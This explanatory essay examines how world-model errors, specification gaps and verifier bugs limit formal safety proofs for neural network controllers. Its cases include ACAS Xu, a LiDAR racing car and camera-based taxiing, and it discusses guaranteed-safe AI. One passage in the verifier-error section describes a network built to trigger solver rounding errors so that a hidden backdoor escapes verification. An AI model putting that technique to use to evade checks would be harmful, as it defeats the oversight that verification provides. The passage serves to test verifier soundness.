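# World-model error in guaranteed-safe AI and the lessons of neural network verification

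## What does a proof about a neural network establish?

Neural network verification uses computation to prove that a neural network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set. It matters most where a network steers an aircraft or brakes a car, because testing samples does not show what happens on untested inputs. Guaranteed-safe AI is a more recent family of proposals to extend such proofs to AI systems in general, by proving them safe relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of their surroundings. Proofs about small networks also depend on world models, usually tiny ones, so there is already some experience of how such proofs fare when the model is wrong.

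### The network as a function

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a function that takes a list of n real numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a list of m real numbers, such as a score for each possible label. The function is a long sequence of simple steps, most of which multiply their inputs by constants set during training and add up the results. Activation functions come between these linear steps. Most verification work assumes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a very small example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which is one linear step followed by one ReLU.

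To verify a neural network f, the user picks an input set D and an output set P, and the verifier determines whether f(x) lies in P for every x in D. For a network that reads handwritten digits, D might contain every version of one image in which no pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) changes by more than 0.1, and P might contain the outputs that give the original label. Such a proof is narrower than a proof that an image classifier is correct, which is out of reach because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat.

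The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One prototype replaces a very large table of rules with 45 small networks that score five possible turn advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. In one property that researchers have checked, D is the set of all situations in which the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the system's own aircraft is fast. P requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500. D contains far more points than anyone could test one by one.

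### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Over any region of inputs where every ReLU stays in one state, on or off, the network is a single linear function, which is easy to check. Complete verifiers use this by splitting the problem into cases. Some use a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic to search for an input that breaks the property. Others write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, with a variable that is 0 or 1 for the state of each ReLU. Branch-and-bound verifiers first compute outer bounds on the output, which takes little compute, and split only where those bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. For example, suppose we want to prove that g(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is at most 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately gives only g(x) ≤ 2, which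 is too loose. Splitting at x = 0 gives two linear cases, g(x) = x on the right, where the second ReLU is off, and g(x) = −x on the left, where the first is off. In both cases g(x) is at most 1, so the property holds.

A network with k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ cases to check. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, or roughly 10⁹⁰ combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. In practice, though, most units never change state over a small input set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports only 7 undecided units out of 500 in the first pass over one benchmark controller. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid recent gains in the scale that verifiers can handle and names α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that runs on graphics processors, as the state of the art.

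A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it can certify every true one, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that a program that searches for counterexamples and certifies whenever it finds none is complete, but it will certify a false property whenever it fails to find a counterexample that exists. Fast bounding methods without case splits are typically sound but incomplete, so they issue no certificates (checkable proofs or bounds) for false properties but fail to certify some true ones. Definitions vary slightly, and the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also requires that a complete solver never return "unknown".

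Both words describe how the verifier's verdict relates to one mathematical statement, that the network maps every x in D into P. A better verifier can decide more such statements and handle larger networks, but it can't determine whether D and P were the right sets to choose.

### One run of the network, or the whole loop

All the properties so far are input-output properties, also called open-loop properties, which concern a single run of the network. Another ACAS Xu property of this type requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that satisfying such properties does not prove the system safe. Safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn command, and the system runs continuously, so a later run may issue a different advisory.

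People want a collision-avoidance system to satisfy a closed-loop property, meaning a property of the network and its surroundings as they act on each other over time. Bak and Tran define a collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation when vertical separation has been lost, and their closed-loop property is that no permitted flight path leads to one.

To prove anything of this kind, someone has to write the surroundings down. Akinwande and colleagues do it with one update rule:

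next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state (positions, speeds, angles), u(x) is the network's output, F gives the motion that would happen without the network, B converts the network's output into a physical effect, ε is a disturbance from a stated set, and δ is the length of a time step. The system is safe if it cannot reach an unsafe state within T steps (the horizon of the guarantee) and every path reaches a stated goal. Everything in the rule except u is the world model, so changing F or the permitted disturbances changes the theorem.

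Ivanov, Weimer, Alur and colleagues (2018) explained in *Verisig* that ordinary input-output tools could not handle such statements by themselves, because those tools work with piecewise-linear constraints and the physics is often nonlinear. Researchers therefore built new provers, which have improved a great deal. One benchmark in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues is a cruise controller that must keep its distance from a braking car ahead. Five of the six tools certified it, the fastest in half a second and the slowest in 111 seconds. All five proved the same theorem, which covers only five seconds of driving, with one fixed braking command for the car ahead and no disturbance.

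### What the proof takes as given

A guarantee about a working system depends on four things that the verifier does not check: the input set, the property, the model of the surroundings, and whether the running program computes the same function that the verifier analysed. An input-output proof can be correct without any world model, but concluding from it that a car or an aircraft is safe requires one.

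People choose the input set, and it may leave out inputs that occur in use. The set of slightly brighter and darker digits described above excludes the same digit with a drip of ink in the corner, because the drip changes a few pixels by much more than 0.1. A certificate for that set therefore does not guarantee how the network will label the stained digit, although a human reader would still recognize it.

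The property a proof establishes can be too weak for its purpose. For example, a natural property for a robot is that it never moves right when there is an obstacle to its right, but a robot can satisfy this and still drive backwards into a wall. Albarghouthi reports that he and a number of others in the field think specifying properties is harder than verifying them.

A proof about a neural network also depends on assumptions about its surroundings, including its sensors. Bak and Tran list theirs: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the aircraft keeps its own speed constant and follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the sensors have no noise. They call many of these assumptions fairly strong, but argue that a system should be safe at least under ideal conditions. In the emergency-braking system of *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025),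 a neural network detects obstacles and a separate controller chooses the braking force. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car does not brake at all, so a proof about the controller is of little use without a model of how the detector fails. Akinwande and colleagues verify a camera-based braking system by replacing the camera with an image-generating network, so their proof covers only images that this network can generate.

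The last item matters because verifiers analyse a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds its numbers and may add them in a different order. Szász and colleagues show that the program can behave differently from the function.

### A car on a wet road

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. A neural network receives the sensed distance and outputs a braking command. A verifier has proved that the network commands full braking at every sensed distance of 12 m or less, and we assume it does not brake earlier. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops in v²/(2a) metres. On a dry road the brakes deliver 5 m/s², so the car needs 100/10 = 10 m and stops 2 m short of the obstacle.

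On a wet road, the same command slows the car at 4 m/s². The car now needs 100/8 = 12.5 m to stop but has only 12 m, so it is still moving at 2 m/s when it hits.

The proof about the network still holds. The network commands full braking for every sensed distance up to 12 m, and a verifier with unlimited computing time would return the same result in rain or sun. The step from "full braking" to "stops within 12 m" failed because it requires a deceleration of at least 100/24, or about 4.17 m/s². The 2.5 m between the predicted and actual stopping distances is model error, the difference between what the world model predicts and what happens. Other errors invalidate the same step on a dry road. If the sensor overstates the distance by more than 2 m, braking begins with less than 10 m to go.

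A closed-loop proof would bring this step inside the theorem, where a verifier can check it, but only for the decelerations the engineer specifies. With a = 5 m/s², the theorem is true but useless in the rain. If it has to hold for every value from 4 to 5, it is false, and a complete verifier would eventually return the wet-road crash as a counterexample. The engineer could then make the network brake from 13 m. A good prover therefore helps here, provided someone has thought to include wet roads.

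Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, carried out a real version of this exercise for a car that follows another on a highway. They compute stopping positions from the same formula and use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a controller which obeys certain conditions never collides, however long the trip, even if reaction time and braking force vary within bounds. The proof assumes that the car can always reach a minimum deceleration, so the theorem doesn't apply on a road that allows less. They also found a mismatch between the task's written specification and the simulator that came with it. In its default configuration, the simulator implements "brake" by lowering a target speed one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s and speeds up. Their guarantee therefore covers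 the specification and not the simulator's default behaviour, and they had to train a new network whose brake action slows the car.

### The same kind of proof for general AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by combining a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable) and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They note that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, but harm depends on outcomes. As in the step from braking command to stopping distance, the guarantee is conditional on the model. This model is far larger, however, because it has to cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification. For a general system, those effects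 run through human users, the world economy and ecosystems, for which nobody has an equivalent of the stopping-distance formula v²/2a.

Errors in the world model, rather than the precision of the prover, may set the limit on such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the model to be imperfect. They want it to allow for more than can really happen, where feasible, and they want the strength of the guarantee to reflect the model's uncertainty. They also want it to be possible to monitor the model's assumptions while the system runs. How much these measures can achieve depends on how large the errors are and where they come from, and the most direct evidence on that comes from networks that engineers have already verified.

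## What happened when verified networks met their surroundings?

In a few cases, researchers have studied a verified network as part of a larger system, either by extending the proof to the surroundings or by running the real machine. This section describes three of them in detail, each with a different weak point: a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, a model racing car, and an aircraft that steers by camera.

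### ACAS Xu: the proved property did not prevent collisions

The ACAS Xu prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has six layers of 50 units. Once a second, the system runs the network for the current combination and issues one of five advisories: do nothing, weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second).

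Verifiers have proved that these networks command a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, a property called φ3. Violating φ3 would be dangerous, but a network that satisfies it can still turn the wrong way or too late.

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the aircraft never collide under any of the conditions for which the designers trained the networks. These include own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds up to 1,200, and encounters that begin more than 60,760 feet apart. They assume perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight, all of which make collisions easier to avoid. This would weaken a proof, because real conditions are harder, but it makes a counterexample more convincing. Real intruders can fly straight, so a collision found under these assumptions could happen, and sensor noise or a slow pilot could not explain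 it. Earlier simulations with imperfect sensing and control had put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, but they did not show whether the imperfections or the networks were responsible.

Their method is backward reachability, which starts from the collisions and works out what could have come before them:

1. Cover all possible collisions with small cells. Only relative position matters, so the intruder can sit at the origin and fly due east. With cells 500 feet wide, speeds in bands of 100 feet per second and headings in bands of 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells to check.
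2. For each cell, compute every state the two aircraft could have been in one second earlier. The advisory stays fixed within that second and the equations of motion are then linear, so it is possible to run them backwards exactly.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and discard the ones where the networks would have issued a different advisory from the one that step 2 assumed.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the system cannot reach that collision. If the trail leads back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

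Step 3 only works if there are finitely many states to try, so Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. This lets them run the networks without reasoning about individual ReLUs, but any proof covers only the system with rounded inputs. To test the original system, they replay each collision path without rounding. If the replay ends safely, they halve the size of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually produces either a proof for some rounded version or a real collision in the original.

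Producing collisions took less than a minute, and they also occurred in the original system. In one, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps the aircraft turning, which is the kind of response φ3 requires. About a minute later the two are 309 feet apart, inside the 500-foot limit. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, though the designers would probably have to retrain the networks.

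Bak and Tran find a second case particularly concerning. An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the system's own aircraft flies at 114. The aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, and based on their starting positions and speeds, the intruder would pass more than 4,000 feet away if the aircraft flew on. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network commands a right turn. The right turns continue for the next 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 253 feet apart. φ3 does not apply because the intruder is behind. Bak and Tran point out that such a system could still look good on the usual measure, which compares the number of near-collisions in many simulations with and without the system, because it could prevent many collisions while creating a few new ones.

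Another collision, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, seems to come from how the designers encoded the input. A few seconds before impact, the angle to the intruder crosses from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network's input changes by 360 degrees, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes of computing, but it covers only the version with rounded inputs, not the original networks. Just below that range, at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system with the aircraft flying at 964.

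Ordinary testing would have found few of these cases. The developers had originally evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they were converging from different altitudes, the average was 0.07. Across 150 million same-altitude encounters, simulation found no collision with an own speed above 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

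The proof of φ3 was correct, but φ3 was not the property that people needed. World-model error does not explain the collisions either, because they happen in an idealised world that is simpler than the real one. The case does give some support to the view that better provers matter. Earlier closed-loop proofs had covered only small sets of starting positions or simplified variants of the system. One of them fixed the two speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and took 227 hours of processor time, while the new method took about a minute for the same speeds. Searching the whole operating range required a better algorithm, and the first such search found the collisions.

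### The F1/10 car: the sensor model was wrong

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) ran verified networks on an F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car that drives through hallways with right-angled turns. Its only sensor is LiDAR, which measures how far each of its laser rays travels before hitting something. Ten times a second, a network turns these distances into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle stays constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

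The world model combines the bicycle model, a standard simplification that tracks the car's position, speed and heading, with a purely geometric model of the LiDAR. If a wall is a distance d from the car, a ray at an angle α from the shortest line to that wall reports d/cos α. So with a wall 0.75 metres away, a ray at 60 degrees should report 1.5 metres. If there is nothing within 5 metres, the ray reports 5 metres. The model assumes that every ray that hits a wall returns to the sensor.

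Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers on 21 rays each, six with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and six with the newer TD3. They then used their verifier, Verisig, to check a closed-loop property. A car that starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre band in the middle of the hallway must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which takes it through the first turn. Verisig proved this for seven controllers. It ran out of time on four others and crashed on the last, so the lack of a proof doesn't mean that those five were unsafe.

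Only about 10% of the verification time went to the network. The rest went to the car and its surroundings, which were just bare walls. Near a corner, a ray may hit one of several walls depending on exactly where the car is. The verifier has to follow each possibility separately, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Rays nearly parallel to a wall are also difficult, because a tiny uncertainty about the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty about the distance the ray measures. Verisig verified one controller that used 41 rays and none that used 61, while a full scan has 1,081.

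The team then drove the real car through a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the model. Some of the real hallway's surfaces were reflective, and when a ray bounces off one of these, the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction. The team ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with nothing covered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is an easier test than the 0.3-metre margin in the proof. The table totals the results by training algorithm and by whether Verisig had found a proof.

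| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with a proof (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| DDPG with a proof (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All with a proof (7) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| TD3 without a proof (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG without a proof (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| All without a proof (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, controllers with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and controllers without one in 90%. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surroundings resemble the model. These results don't really support that conclusion, since the controllers without a proof did about as well. They do suggest that the LiDAR model was fairly accurate in these conditions, although some faults remained and caused the crashes that occurred.

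With the surfaces uncovered, the controllers with a proof were safe in 67% of runs, compared with 58% for those without. Five of the seven controllers with a proof were safe in 9 of 10 runs, but the other two were safe in only 0 and 2. The one that scored 0 hit a wall in every run, despite a proof that it would never come within 0.3 metres of one. An engineer could have predicted safety better from how a controller was trained than from whether it had a proof. Every TD3 controller was safe in 9 of 10 runs, including the one without a proof, while the DDPG controllers with a proof did worse than those without.

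The verification did produce one useful warning, which came from the settings it needed rather than from its verdict. Verisig splits the starting band into slices to keep its approximations tight. Slices of 0.5 centimetres were enough for all five TD3 controllers with a proof, but the two DDPG controllers needed slices of 0.2 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for thinner slices as a sign that a network may be more sensitive to small changes in its inputs, and these two were the ones that crashed. With only two such controllers, this is suggestive at best.

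After the crashes, the team added the fault to the simulation by deleting five random rays around the turn. The simulated cars then failed in much the same pattern as the real ones. The DDPG controller that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. Once the team had seen the error in the world model, it was easy to describe and reproduce, but they could not train a controller that coped reliably with missing rays. Others have since built such faults into their models, and *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses a controller from this experiment with three or five rays missing.

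In this case the property was good and the proofs were, as far as anyone knows, correct. But the proofs assumed that every ray returns, and in the hallway where the car drove, some did not.

### Taxiing by camera: proofs about generated images

The input set of a network that steers by camera is hard even to write down. A proof that an aircraft stays on the runway should cover every image the camera might deliver, and nobody has a formula for the set of images that look like a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the camera with a learned image generator. Its example is a small network that uses a camera on the right wing of a Cessna to guide the plane as it taxis at 5 metres per second. The work belongs to a line of research around TaxiNet, which *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous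 Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes as the perception network of an experimental Boeing system for following the centreline of a taxiway.

The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. The network estimates both from an image, and a simple rule converts the estimates into a steering angle. The generator turns a state into an image. Katz and colleagues trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator also takes two numbers that represent everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

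Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input produces a single network that maps four numbers to a steering angle, which is small enough for a verifier. Katz and colleagues split the states into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each cell, for any permitted value of the two extra numbers. They then used the equations of motion to find all the cells that the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight, it gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

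When an image generator stands in for a camera, the proof covers only the images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues say this clearly, and they offer evidence that the generated images are close enough to the true ones. The two sets of images look similar, the controller makes similar errors on both, and simulated aircraft follow similar paths from nine starting positions. They also measure what they call recall, the fraction of training images that are within a given distance of some image the generator can produce. On their scale, a distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black.

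Recall is a reasonable way of comparing two generators, and it correctly exposed one that had failed to learn what the centreline dashes look like. It is much weaker as a link between the proof and an actual aircraft, for a few reasons:

- The distances are not zero. Katz and colleagues think it unlikely that the generator reproduces any training image exactly, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover a single image in their own data. A small distance between two images doesn't guarantee similar steering angles either.
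- They computed recall on the same images that they had used to train the generator.
- The "camera" was a flight simulator, X-Plane 11. All 10,000 images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the team left other weather conditions and times of day to future work. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* later looked at bright and dark lighting as separate scenarios.
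- At the extremes of the two extra numbers, the generator produced images with visible flaws. The team dealt with this by restricting those numbers to a narrower range, which also narrows what the proof covers.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, wrote the missing link down as an explicit assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the camera's image in state s under conditions ω, and g(s, z) the generator's image for the same state with extra numbers z. They assume that for every s and ω there is some z with

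‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

The assumption is that every possible camera image lies within a distance ε of something the generator can produce. They then check the controller on every image within ε of a generated one. If the assumption holds, this implies safety with the real camera. This is an improvement because it makes explicit exactly what would have to be true. But the assumption covers all states and all conditions, and no finite collection of photographs can establish that. Ma and colleagues say that in practice the assumption depends on having enough training data and a rich enough generator.

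They sample the starting state, which introduces an error they can bound. If they check 1,000 random starting states, then by their bound, the true proportion of safe ones is, with 99% confidence, at most about 5 percentage points below the proportion they verified. There is no similar formula for the error from the camera assumption.

Provers have recently become much better at verifying neural networks that control systems from camera images. On a benchmark for camera-based braking, with the starting conditions divided into 10,000 cells, the method of *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) left 38% of the cells undecided. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all 10,000. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, using 1,043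 hours on a graphics processor.

Akinwande and colleagues also measured how well the image generator in that benchmark reproduces images it had not seen in training. It scored 0.449 on structural similarity, where 1 means the images are identical. It gets the average brightness about right but loses the structure of the scene. The benchmark now has a complete answer for every cell, but those answers are about a car whose camera images don't look much like the road. A generator that Akinwande and colleagues trained themselves scored 0.713 on the same greyscale images, and 0.823 against 0.489 on a colour version. On the simpler runway images, it scored 0.904, compared with 0.849 for the generator that Katz and colleagues used. These are worthwhile gains, but Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and their images also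 come from a simulator.

The taxiing case differs from the other two in that nobody has reported the aircraft leaving the runway. But it gives no reason to believe that the proof applies to a real aircraft.

### Hardware tests in 2025 and 2026

Few groups have tried verified controllers on physical machines since then, and the results are mixed. The most informative test is in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* by Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), who trained very small networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor drone. Their guarantee is statistical, not a proof over all inputs. If none of many random simulated scenarios fails, they conclude with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such scenarios would, which requires at least about 460 runs. The scenarios include random sensor and motor noise, but the simulator generates all of them.

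The quadrotor experiments compared two designs: a network that does all the steering, and a network that adds corrections to a fixed linear controller derived from an approximate model of the drone. At 50 control steps per second, the second design passed verification at all five network sizes, against three of five for the pure network, and had a larger verified safe region on average. On the real drone, the pure network flew the course, but the design with the linear controller crashed at both 50 and 100 steps per second.

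Cao and colleagues attributed the crashes to a mismatch between the model and the drone. The fixed controller depended on the approximate model, and the network had not learned to compensate for the model's errors. To support this, they ran both designs in a more detailed simulation built on the manufacturer's model. The mismatch there was small, and the design that crashed in reality did better. On the cart and pole, the pure network balanced the pole at both control rates, while verified controllers of other designs wobbled or became unstable.

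Some controllers did hold up. The pure networks that Cao and colleagues flew went from simulation to hardware without further training. Two months earlier, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) had reported that statistically verified controllers for the same two kinds of machine consistently beat established alternatives in physical experiments, including under severe disturbances. It also proposed using the size of the verified region to indicate a controller's quality before deployment. The quadrotor crashes count against relying on that indicator alone, because the design that crashed had the larger verified regions. Ma and colleagues report good results for a model car that follows a lane in a physical miniature environment.

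Other projects did not get as far as finding out whether the world model was good enough. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify controllers for a gliding drone inspired by the Alsomitra seed, and reached the limits of both verification tools they used. Akinwande and colleagues had a similar problem with the braking car. A larger network with attention layers estimated distances more than twice as accurately as a simpler one, but in the same computing time they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for the simpler network. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore have to choose a less accurate network.

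### How much weight these cases can bear

Three cases are not enough to estimate how often verified systems fail. Researchers picked them because they were challenging but small enough to attempt, and collisions make more interesting papers than uneventful drives. Only the F1/10 crashes involved a real machine, and those tests had ten runs per controller and setting, all in a single hallway. The ACAS Xu collisions happened in simulation, to an early prototype. The drone crashes are useful evidence because a different group reported them seven years later, on a different machine, and they had a similar cause.

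The prover and the world model are also partly linked problems, because the limits of verifiers affected what people modelled. Ivanov and colleagues fixed the throttle to keep the verification manageable, and they simplified the equations of motion because most tools don't support one of the functions involved. In the taxiing work, the network receives images of 8 by 16 grey pixels instead of the original 200 by 360 in colour, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* lists this among the simplifications that made the verification tractable. A stronger prover would allow richer models, which would remove some model error.

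This probably would not have helped the racing car, though. The team had not included reflections in its LiDAR model, so a verifier that could handle all 1,081 rays would still have proved the same kind of theorem about a hallway without reflections. The team discovered the problem by driving the car. They could risk crashing it because it was small, the runs lasted seven seconds, and hitting a wall did little harm.

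## How much of the gap comes from the verifier's own arithmetic?

The proofs in the cases above seem to have been correct, but verifiers compute with rounded numbers, so we should check how often their certificates are wrong. A verifier error is a bug or rounding problem in the verifier that makes it certify a false statement about the network. Even a verifier with no such errors could leave what Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) call an implementation gap, which is a mismatch between the exact function the verifier analyses and the program engineers deploy.

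### Errors inside the verifier

Some complete verifiers pass part of the problem to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs. These solvers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and ignore constraint violations smaller than a set tolerance. A solver can therefore miss a counterexample, and the verifier then certifies a false property. Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network that triggers numerical errors in the solver and used it to hide a backdoor, a component that changes the network's behaviour when activated. When Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on this network, three that rely on numerical optimisation missed the backdoor, one stopped with a solver error, and four detected it.

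Verifier errors also happen when nobody is trying to cause them, and they are hard to notice because there is usually nothing to check a result against when only one tool can decide the property. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, the verifier Marabou certified every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a common type of image network. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

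Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount this episode and propose, as a remedy, testing verifiers on networks with known errors. They train each network both to misclassify a few randomly chosen points by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. A planted error counts as hidden only if strong attacks fail to find it, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, these points were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

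All 206 properties are false, so any certificate for one of them is an error. α,β-CROWN and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, each issued up to 10 false certificates, depending on their settings. The 2023 version of Marabou issued 29. The 2024 version and PyRAT issued none, though neither could run the transformer networks.

The 10 false certificates came from a programming mistake, not from limited numerical precision. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a software library that handles average pooling, a step that replaces each patch of an image with its average. The code was written for patches that sit edge to edge, and it returned wrong bounds without warning when they did not. The library's developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. Nobody has established why Marabou failed, but its developers suspect the way it interacts with the commercial solver Gurobi.

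### What the 2026 competition found

VNN-COMP now includes problems with known answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which earned 10 points for each correct result and lost 150 for each incorrect one. The main track had 60 problems from SoundnessBench and 100 from a set called SAT ReLU. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the SAT ReLU networks encode random logic formulas, half of which have a solution, and a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has one.

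Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track:

| Tool | Correct results | Penalties | Where the penalties arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 on images with shifted appearance, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
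| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generators |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | Most benchmarks it entered |

The other five tools had no penalties. One of them, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 correct results. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI tools wrote the code.

These numbers don't translate directly into a rate of false certificates, because they also include penalties for reporting a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate is also an early prototype. But the numbers may miss some false certificates, because when a problem has no known answer, the organisers can detect a false certificate only if another tool finds a counterexample.

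Even so, the best tools appear to be very reliable. α,β-CROWN had one penalty in more than 3,000 results. NeuralSAT came fourth overall, but about 3% of its results were penalized, so the choice of tool matters. When the better tools could not solve a problem, they usually gave no verdict, which is safe but unhelpful. PyRAT decided 21 of the 60 SoundnessBench problems and CORA decided 14, both without a penalty.

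Three tools from different research groups decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition without penalty. Verifier error is therefore unlikely to explain why networks with proofs of this kind can still steer aircraft into collisions.

When tools disagree, it is sometimes unclear which is right. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded differently. With no tolerance for rounding, three tools had incorrect results, and the worst had 55. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶, five tools had incorrect results, and the worst had 437.

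This happens because a tolerance allows counterexamples that don't quite violate the property. Suppose a property requires the output to stay below 1, and the true maximum is 0.9999995. A proof of the property is correct, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a counterexample at the maximum also counts as valid. Since 2026, such a counterexample still earns points but no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and acknowledge that the verdict in such cases can still depend on how a particular machine runs the network.

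In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to issue proofs that other software can check. This would expose verifier errors whatever their cause, as long as the checker is correct. It would not help if the proof is about a different machine from the one in use.

### A correct proof about a different program

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, it therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

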